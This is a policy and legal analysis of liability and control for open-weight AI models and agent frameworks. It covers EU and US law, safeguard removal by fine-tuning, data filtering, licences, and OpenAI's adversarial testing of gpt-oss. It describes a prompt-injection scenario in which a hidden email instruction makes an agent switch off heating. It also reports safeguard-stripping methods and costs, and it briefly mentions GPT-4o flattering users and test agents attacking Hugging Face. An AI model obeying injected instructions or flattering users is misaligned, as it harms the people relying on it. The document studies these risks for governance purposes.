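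The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, when new transparency rules also took effect, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Stanciuc writes that the AI omnibus, a package of amendments, scaled back the Act and delayed a core part of it. The Commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, so some of its early attention has gone to developers of closed models.

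The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must design products securely, handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period and report those that attackers are exploiting. The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and most other requirements will apply from 11 December 2027.

The regulation sets lighter obligations for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, often foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. It cannot be fined for breaking these rules, whereas a manufacturer can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

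The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward. A company that sold a product based on OpenClaw would have all the duties of a manufacturer, including checking the free components it used. Failing to meet those duties could also weaken its position in a lawsuit, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a product defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm at issue.

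### When a later act breaks the chain in American law

The United States has no equivalent of the directive. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites an influential summary of American law that places product liability on commercial sellers of "tangible personal property". Model weights released for free are neither sold nor tangible, so someone hurt by an agent built on them would more likely have to prove that the developer was negligent and that its negligence caused the harm despite what others did afterwards.

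Lawyers call another person's act an intervening cause when it comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. It can relieve the defendant of liability if it was so extraordinary that holding the defendant responsible would be unfair. It usually does not if the defendant should have foreseen it, especially if the risk of such an act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

New York's highest court applied this rule in 1980, in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting*. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site, severely burning a worker. The contractor blamed the driver, but it had failed to put up an adequate barrier, which should have stopped a car from entering the site. Prompt injection is similar. A developer that carelessly left out a protection against hidden instructions can hardly escape liability by blaming the person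 who hid them.

Courts disagree more about liability when someone modifies a product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, also from 1980, an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The same New York court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for the design, even if the alteration was foreseeable. An open-weight developer could similarly argue that it isn't liable when someone trains away a model's refusals.

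Two later New York cases would help the injured person. In 1986, the court allowed a claim about a forklift with a removable overhead guard to proceed, because the maker might have deliberately designed the forklift for use without the guard. In 1998, it held that the maker of a meat grinder could have a duty to warn about removing the guard, even if the removal defeated a claim about the design. The injured person would compare open weights to the forklift, since the developer publishes them in a form that lets people remove the safeguards.

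California law protects manufacturers less. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer is excused for a later modification only if the change was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Open-weight developers would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen the removal of safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several employees of Z.AI, which releases open-weight models, lists such removal as a known risk.

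None of this helps a developer whose software causes harm as released. A user who installs OpenClaw and leaves the approval prompts off has not modified the software.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of both open and closed "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model before deploying it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy.

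SB 53 allows for open releases in one respect, because its requirement that developers explain how they secure model weights covers only unreleased weights. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. Many open-source developers opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to follow California's approach more closely, also has no general exemption for open models. Small open-weight developers mostly fall outside both laws because of their size. Neither law gives injured people a new right to sue for compensation, so the laws help them mainly by providing evidence. A company that ignored a risk described in its own published framework would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

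### One burst pipe, four parties

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights under the Apache licence, and a non-profit publishes an agent framework that runs commands without asking for approval. A hosting firm combines the two, retrains the model to interrupt users less often, and sells the result under its own name as a building-management assistant. A property manager subscribes and connects it to a mailbox and to the heating controls of a block of flats.

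In January, an attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction to turn off the heating, and the agent follows it. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins €12,000 worth of a tenant's furniture.

| Party | Under the EU directive | Under American negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Exempt if the release was non-commercial; otherwise liable if the model itself was defective | Could blame the host's retraining, with a better chance in New York than in California |
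| Framework's non-profit author | Probably exempt | Would have to defend its default, if it owed the tenant a duty at all |
| Hosting firm | Liable if the agent was defective, including because of a free component | The most obvious developer to sue, since it altered, sold and still controlled the agent |
| Property manager | Not liable as a manufacturer, but tenancy and negligence law still apply | Liable if it was careless to give the agent the heating controls without a check |

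In Europe, the hosting firm could not reduce what it owed the tenant by blaming the attacker or the property manager, because the directive allows a reduction only when the injured person, or someone that person is responsible for, was at fault. The firm might deny that the agent was defective, but it sold the agent for managing buildings, and an agent that lets a stranger turn off the heating in January seems unsafe.

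If the model developer had released the weights commercially, the tenant might sue it too. Testing the original weights with the same email in the same framework would help show where the weakness came from. If they also followed the email's instructions, the weakness probably existed at release. If only the retrained version did, the developer could argue that the host had introduced the defect. The developer could also point out that a well-designed product would not let any model turn off the heating without a second check.

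The property manager is the easiest party to connect with the decision to use an agent. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) compares OpenClaw's users to the principals of a human agent, because they set a goal and the agent acts in their name. But the manager may have had no way to know that the host had retrained the model to ask fewer questions.

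After paying the tenant, the host might try to recover some of the money from the model developer. But the host, unlike the tenant, accepted the Apache licence's disclaimer when it downloaded the weights, and courts are more willing to enforce such terms between businesses. The host could therefore bear the whole loss for a defect it did not create.

The tenant would be worse off if the hidden instruction had made the agent send a rent deposit to a thief. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive does not make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for lost money. It cites JPMorgan, which makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. To recover the deposit, the tenant would have to rely on national law or a contract.

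### Suing the authors of open software

OpenAI, Character Technologies, Workday and Perplexity, the defendants in the cases described earlier, all ran at least part of the system that led to the dispute. Some open-weight developers have also faced prominent lawsuits. Authors sued Meta, and Getty Images sued Stability AI, over the works the companies used for training. Those cases offer little guidance on who is legally responsible for what users do with a model after its release.

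Cryptocurrency cases offer closer comparisons, because cryptocurrency also depends on published code that strangers run. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, buyers of fraudulent tokens sued the company behind Uniswap, a trading system that runs on public code. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in 2023, comparing the lawsuit to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in 2025. Those claims concerned securities law, so the ruling would not bind a court deciding whether an agent's developer had been negligent.

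An English case was less favorable to developers. Tulip Trading, a company that said hackers had cut off its access to a fortune in bitcoin, sued the programmers who maintained the bitcoin software to make them write a fix. The programmers replied that they were a shifting group of volunteers who controlled nothing, since anybody could copy the code and run a different version. In 2023, the Court of Appeal let the claim go to trial because a small group might in practice control the software and owe duties to the people who relied on it.

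The case ended before trial, so no court decided whether the programmers had that control. The question would be easier to answer for OpenClaw because, although anyone can copy its code too, its foundation has publicly named the person who continues to make the decisions.

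## Can a developer control an open release after others have modified it?

The bitcoin programmers said they controlled nothing because anybody could copy their code and change it. Developers who publish a model's weights could make the same argument, and they would have a stronger case. The maintainers of an open framework keep more influence, because most of their users probably keep installing the official version.

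### What a host can do that a publisher cannot

Suppose a fraudster has an agent send thousands of messages that appear to come from a bank. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may notice the burst of activity and close the fraudster's account. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list the powers a host has after release and note that a developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy.

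| Power | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Watch use | The developer can see the burst of messages | The developer sees nothing |
| Limit rates | The developer can slow the fraudster down | Only the fraudster's hardware sets a limit |
| Suspend accounts | The developer can lock the fraudster out | There is no account to suspend |
| Investigate | The developer has records of the requests | The developer has only what victims or police pass on |
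| Patch | A new safeguard covers the next request | The fraudster can ignore the new version |
| Withdraw | The model stops working for everyone | The copy keeps working |

A developer that hosts a model it has published keeps these powers over its hosted customers. The powers are less effective after publication, because a customer it suspends can download the same model and keep using it. If another company hosts the model, that company has these powers instead.

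Some users want the developer to have no control. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The US government can run them on classified networks cut off from the internet, without any relationship with OpenAI or any need to negotiate a usage policy.

### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If OpenAI found a similar fault in that model, it could publish a corrected version and ask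 websites to delete the old one, but it could not change the copies people already had.

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, because a company's computers may fetch the same model many times, while someone who downloads it once can pass on copies that no website counts. But the counts are large even for models that few people can run at home. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters and is far too large for an ordinary laptop, had 513,000 downloads within a month of its release, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026).

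People also build new models from the ones they download. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. Most are presumably harmless, such as versions adapted to a particular language. But they may share the original's faults, and if Alibaba fixes a fault, a derived model gets the fix only if its maker repeats the modifications on the corrected version.

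### Changing a model

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples of how to behave, including when to refuse. This second stage changes how the model tends to use its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Anyone who has the model's parameters can change those tendencies again by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model because pretraining, the expensive part, is already done.

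Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 worth of computing. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork could end up with an agent that refuses less often, and might not notice unless it repeated the safety tests, because the original developer's results are weak evidence of how the adapted version behaves.

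Altered models are easy to find. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 uploads to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 in which someone had deliberately removed a model's safeguards. It also counted 8,164 repackaged copies in formats that make a model easier to run on ordinary computers. On GitHub, it found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and classed a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious. These figures are rough, because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

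10a Labs cites an earlier audit of 8,608 altered models, which found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), apparently describing the same audit, reports tens of millions of downloads for these models.

A model that complies may still give a wrong or useless answer. About 41% of the uploads 10a Labs identified were of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at most about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2. Altered models and their copies also make up well under 1% of the more than two million public models on Hugging Face (2026).

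The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But they don't need the skill, because one capable team can alter a model and upload the result for everyone else. The largest models are a partial exception, because altering or even running them takes expensive hardware.

When someone runs an altered model in OpenClaw with its default settings, the agent rarely refuses and the framework doesn't require approval. The agent is then limited only by the computer and accounts it can use.

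### Changing a framework

An approval prompt is ordinary code in the framework, so a programmer can change its default setting or delete it without training data or special hardware. Most users don't need to, because Codex CLI lets them turn its prompts off and OpenClaw has them off by default. Deleting the prompt matters more when somebody passes the altered version on to people who expect approval prompts.

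Anyone can also start a fork, a separate version of the project under new management. When the company behind Terraform, a popular tool for managing cloud computers, adopted a more restrictive licence, more than 140 companies moved to a fork called OpenTofu within six weeks (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, *Don't Trust the Label*, 2026). OpenClaw's maintainers would risk losing users in a similar way if they added approval prompts that nobody could turn off. The threat of a fork therefore limits how strict an open project can be, even with users who never modify the code.

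Maintainers still control the official version, including its defaults, which many people never change. They also control its updates, and OpenClaw needs so many security fixes that users have a practical reason to stay with the official version. Anyone who maintains a fork has to keep copying those fixes or leave its users exposed. Modified models need less upkeep because they keep working the same way without updates.

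Maintainers who run a registry of add-ons, such as OpenClaw's skills, can reject or remove dangerous ones. Users can still install add-ons from elsewhere, but they have to look for them.

The name is the fourth thing maintainers can keep. Permission to copy code does not normally include permission to use the project's trademark, and the Apache licence states this explicitly. Steinberger himself renamed Clawdbot after Anthropic complained about the name. If the OpenClaw Foundation holds the rights to its name, it could object to someone distributing an altered version as "OpenClaw", but it could not stop them from distributing the same code under another name.

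### Filtering the training data

Since a developer cannot remove knowledge from a model after releasing it, it may be better to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents that their filters linked to biological threats. Their strongest filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones. Filtering in two stages, with a keyword list flagging documents and a model then checking them, took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

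The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times the resistance of models with safeguards added after pretraining.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, such as a document supplied by a user. This is a serious weakness for agents, because many of them can search the web. A safeguard added after pretraining helped, but none of the defences the researchers tried withstood an attacker who combined further training with supplied documents.

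Filtering also looks less impressive when measured in dollars rather than training steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. The paper's own experiments used models that predict the properties of proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect grew with model size. Restoring the lost ability in the largest model cost about $80 at most.

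An attacker also needs the right data and some expertise, which may be harder to get than $100. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle the data would be.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the lost knowledge harder to restore. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical documents. Then, at regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. They measured how much medical text each model needed afterwards to catch up with an unfiltered one:

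- a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens
- a model of the same size with their method needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many

The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model tested, so the method may work even better in larger ones, though nobody yet knows whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model, so the training required is still small even with a twentyfold increase.

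Filtering works best on knowledge that most users don't need. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove much of a model's knowledge of a scientific field but does little about general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. They leave open whether it can help prevent hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering is even less useful against ordinary accidents with agents, because an agent needs to know how to delete files to tidy a folder.

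### Training a model to resist changes

Other researchers try to protect a model after pretraining, either by making its refusals harder to undo or by making it unlearn dangerous knowledge. Researchers who propose these methods often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have generally broken even the best methods within several hundred steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

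Part of the problem is that each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests, and current defences of this kind mostly failed them. Tse and colleagues describe the more ambitious idea of confining dangerous abilities to a separate part of the model during pretraining and leaving that part out of the release. So far, researchers have shown this only in small models.

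Casper and colleagues do not expect any safeguard to survive enough training on enough data. They think developers can only hope to make harmful changes troublesome enough. Even thousands of training steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Few developers report trying to control their open models after others modify them. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most popular open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training the model to resist changes. Only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported testing what a hostile user could turn the model into. The others may have done some of this work without writing about it.

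Some developers now delay publishing a model's weights because they cannot undo it. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have withdrawn the model. Such a delay helps only with problems found before the weights are published. China may come to require something similar. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the government is moving towards security reviews for the most advanced models before their open release.

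### Do licence terms survive copying?

OpenClaw's MIT licence does not restrict what people use the software for, so its developers could not invoke the licence against someone who used the agent for fraud. Some model developers instead use "responsible AI" licences, which typically add about 13 restrictions on use, according to the think tank CEPA. These licences are meant to bind everyone who later adapts the model.

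In practice, developers who build on a model usually stop stating the restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues traced the licence labels of popular datasets and models into the applications built on them. When a model had a licence written specifically for AI, the application kept that type of licence only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a recognisable licence label had dropped it.

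Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, found much the same when people made new models from old ones. They examined 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories and measured how many descendants of a restricted model still showed any public sign of the restrictions. The share halved about every 1.31 steps:

share still showing restrictions ≈ (½)^(steps ÷ 1.31)

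By this formula, about 59% of models one step from the original would still show the restrictions, but only about 20% of models three steps away would. By the seventh step, only 9% of models had enough public evidence to judge which restrictions applied.

Neither study shows that the restrictions had lost their legal force. An obligation still applies when its label is missing, but a developer may never learn of it, or may falsely claim not to have known. A licence is also unlikely to deter fraudsters, who are already breaking criminal law.

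The loss is not inevitable. Xu and colleagues found no comparable loss among Python software packages, which declare their licences in machine-readable form. They also simulated two rules that Hugging Face could adopt. Automatically copying the parent model's licence helped little unless the site enforced the rule almost everywhere, because in many model families the original model had no licence to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked with only moderate enforcement.

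### Removal by hosting sites

Hosting sites can delete an altered model, but by then somebody has usually copied it. The second-largest repackager that 10a Labs identified, which had 936 models, later disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models remained in circulation.

Hosting sites might achieve more by concentrating on the repackagers. At least 1,055 accounts uploaded original altered models, but three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies. Software developers also seem to depend on those copies. 10a Labs found that new applications increased as altered models became easier to install, rather than when people uploaded more of them. Making the models harder to install could therefore deter casual users, though not determined ones.

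Closing an entire account could remove mostly harmless models. One of the three accounts has repackaged more than 26,000 models, and only about 6% of them were altered to remove safeguards. Checking models individually would be slow on a site with two million of them. It would be more practical to start with the most popular, since the top 200 account for nearly half of all downloads.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models would, on its own, push the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. Removing altered models carries the same risk on a smaller scale. If they moved to private file-sharing, fewer people would come across them, but they would also be harder for researchers to count.

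### Tracing where a model came from

Records of a model's origin could help investigators work out who changed it. A developer can hide an identifying mark, called a watermark, in the model's parameters. Researchers can also compare two models' parameters to see whether one descends from the other. In the burst-pipe example, this comparison could help show whose model the hosting firm had retrained.

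According to Casper and colleagues, current watermarks can become undetectable after common changes, including fine-tuning and compression. Comparing two models takes little computation, but mapping all the models on a site would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods cannot handle models made by merging several others. In theory, a developer could also prove mathematically how it trained a model, but for large models this still takes too much computation to be practical.

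A curious outsider can sometimes discover that a product uses an open model. When the coding company Cursor built a product on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 without saying so, an independent developer found out within hours, according to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*. Cursor's co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed it, and Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised partnership. Cursor was easy to trace because it sold a public product, whereas outsiders have nothing to inspect when someone runs an altered model at home.

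### Duties on hosts and deployers

Tse and colleagues regard hosting sites and deployers as the main remaining points of control after an open release. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can watch for abuse, check customers' identities and suspend accounts, just as OpenAI can with its closed models. Duties on these companies would matter most for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. The duties would not affect someone running a small model on a laptop, or a host in a country that doesn't enforce them.

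*Responsibility follows control* points out that deployers, who build products on a model, decide which data and tools it can reach, which actions need human approval and what to log. Limits on access still work when someone has altered the model, just as they do against prompt injection.

For well-meaning deployers, this probably protects better than any attempt to make models resist changes. It also deals with accidents, which filtering and licence terms mostly do not. It does not stop deployers who intend harm, because they set their own agents' limits.

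### Closed models have leaks too

Developers also lack full control over closed models. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who used such a service to remove a model's protections. The company could at least detect this and cut off access. Copying is harder to prevent. A competitor can train its own model on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, and a thief who obtained the weights could spread them as widely as any open release.

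A company can also have all the powers listed in the table and still fail to use them in time, as OpenAI did when its test agents attacked Hugging Face.

Openness also helps people find faults. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some of this research requires access to the parameters, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders. People look for faults in open code too, as the many security reports about OpenClaw show.

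Finding a fault in an open release does not fix it in every copy. OpenClaw's maintainers can release an update when someone reports a fault, but a report about an open-weight model may reach attackers while thousands of people are still using the faulty version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers can study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Defenders can also study open models and act on what they find. A hospital that discovers a weakness in its copy can retrain the model or add a safeguard immediately. With a closed model, the hospital could restrict staff use but would have to wait for the developer to fix the model.

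## How do developers justify releasing or withholding a model?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a developer has to judge the danger before publishing. Developers who release weights often argue that the model adds little to what people can already do. A developer that keeps the weights private can give different customers different safeguards, or hold the model back until it behaves better.

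### The marginal-risk argument

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a release's marginal risk as the extent to which it increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The argument for releasing a model runs as follows:

1. People can already cause the harm in question with existing tools.
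2. The release would therefore add little risk.
3. The release would bring large benefits.
4. The developer should therefore release the model.

The argument for releasing a new model is persuasive if the concern is that it can write convincing phishing emails. Many models that anyone can download already do this, so withholding another would hardly hinder a fraudster, but it might inconvenience a clinic that wants to run a model on its own computers to keep patients' records on site.

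Tse and colleagues accept open release for models that offer only what is already cheap and easy to get. They would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model well behind them would need only simple checks, while an open model that moved ahead would need outside audits and continuous monitoring.

The first premise is weaker when the existing tools are closed, because their developers can still cut off a fraudster's access. A developer that treats closed models as equivalent to its own downloadable one will underestimate what the release adds. Tse and colleagues account for this by treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

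The second premise depends on measurements that are often rough. When the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026, it reported a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. Amazon (2026) got 30.1% when it ran the test on Large 4. Differences in set-up probably explain the gap, but its size makes it hard to tell whether a new model is slightly more capable than existing ones. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

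Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose every developer accepts a release that raises some risk by 5% over the level that earlier releases have already created. After n releases:

total risk = original risk × 1.05ⁿ

If each release raises the risk by 5%, the risk doubles after 15 releases. Each release also becomes one of the "existing tools" that the next developer cites to justify its own.

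The baseline for that comparison changes quickly. In Amazon's December 2026 tests, two closed models from the previous generation, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 20.8% and 13.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 63.3%, and Amazon's own open-weight model, Ergo, scored 46.2%. A developer can therefore justify releasing a much more capable model by comparing it with these open models than by comparing it with the older closed ones.

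One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, does something like this for new chemical and biological weapons. Its test is whether a model could replace scarce experts, and it suggests comparing the model against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With that baseline, a new model does not look harmless just because similar models have been released since then.

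A developer can use a fixed baseline to measure how far the risk has grown, but not to judge whether withholding one model would help. If an equally dangerous model is already public, withholding a second one prevents little harm, even if releasing the first was a mistake. Each developer can therefore be right about its own release, even though the releases together create a level of risk that none of them would have chosen.

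Anthropic has faced the same problem with closed models. In 2026 it gave up its commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow those recommendations only where it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing so too. The argument is plausible, but every company can make it about its rivals.

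### Benefits and accidents

The third premise, like the second, should cover only what a new model adds to existing ones. If similar open models exist, a new one adds little risk, but it may also add little benefit, because the clinic could have used one of the others. To show a benefit, the developer has to point to something the existing models lack, such as a lower price or a supplier in a country its customers trust.

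People also disagree about whether open models benefit attackers or defenders more. Developers often say that open models help defenders find and fix security flaws. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) is doubtful, because an attacker needs only one successful exploit while defenders must guard against all of them. Defenders also can't fully trust AI tools in the systems attackers are most likely to target. Zhang cites early polling that suggests experts increasingly expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term.

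Open weights also provide only partial transparency. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, said in July 2026 that people want to know what data went into a model, especially in healthcare, government and humanitarian work. But most open-weight developers do not fully disclose their training data (Fortune, 2026).

The marginal-risk argument also applies much better to deliberate misuse than to accidents. An attacker looks for the most useful tool, so a second tool of equal quality changes little. But if a cheap new model leads a million more people to run agents, there will be more accidents, such as agents deleting the wrong files, even if the model is no more accident-prone than its rivals. The same is true of a framework such as OpenClaw, even though other software can also run commands without asking.

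### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI used this argument when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Newer models have long since surpassed every model involved, but OpenAI documented the decision unusually well.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release an open model. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* describes gpt-oss as a move to compete with Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

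Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss itself to test what an attacker could do by retraining the model. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to that risk. OpenAI assumed the attacker had technical skill, good equipment and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

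OpenAI first rewarded the larger of the two gpt-oss models for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it further in two fields:

- In biology, the model practised with a web browser and specialist data. The data included laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes for it to find.
- In hacking, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

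OpenAI then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, its own closed model, which it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too. OpenAI also compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, as a baseline for what people could already download.

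| Tests of the retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the most capable, though often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking | Worse on the challenges; neither could break into simulated networks without hints | Not compared |

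OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its hostile training. OpenAI released gpt-oss after deciding that doing so might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available.

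The comparison with other open models was uneven because OpenAI retrained only its own model. Wallace and colleagues explain that they lacked the capacity to retrain the others. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it was, so it does not undermine the decision to release gpt-oss.

### What the gpt-oss tests could not show

Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for the hard steps in making a weapon. A high score suggests a model could help with those steps, but nobody tested whether it helped a novice complete them. OpenAI's training data was also fairly small, and its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

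The hacking results depended on the framework as well as the model. OpenAI gave gpt-oss basic tools, and many of its failures, such as managing its time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, had little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a framework that tracked progress and delegated work to other agents might have improved its performance.

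The risk from a published model can grow even though its weights never change, because agent frameworks keep improving after the release. Steinberger published the first version of what became OpenClaw about three months after gpt-oss came out, and anyone can connect the 2025 gpt-oss weights to a framework from 2026.

Attackers can also retry failed attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but would be less of an obstacle to a well-funded attacker privately searching public code for flaws.

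The study focused on what a malicious person could do with gpt-oss. It did not measure how often an agent running the model would exceed an ordinary user's instructions, so it does little to help predict accidents.

Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, could gradually reach a dangerous level. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new ways to release models safely.

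OpenAI's open releases since then have been less powerful or more specialised. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check content against a written policy, and in 2026 it donated OpenClaw Enterprise to the OpenClaw Foundation. Amazon's December 2026 comparison covers seven open-weight models, none of them from OpenAI. The omission suggests OpenAI no longer has an open model near the front of the field.

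### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

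A security company might need to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. A criminal might make the same request, and the model often can't distinguish between the two using only the text. Anthropic can check organisations before giving them access, which lets it help the company without offering the same help to everyone.

Under the marginal-risk argument, a developer makes one release decision that covers everyone. Anthropic instead has to justify access for each group separately, which is easier. This works only while Anthropic keeps the weights private. If it published them, people could train away Fable's refusals and run the model without the safeguards that Anthropic applies on its servers, which would give them something close to Mythos.

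Vetting can also exclude defenders with few resources. A large security firm can apply and wait, while a volunteer who maintains a small free software project may not qualify or may never apply. Attackers might still use an open model to search that volunteer's code for flaws.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models despite this division. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the pause would last until the company's misuse filters improved.

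### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

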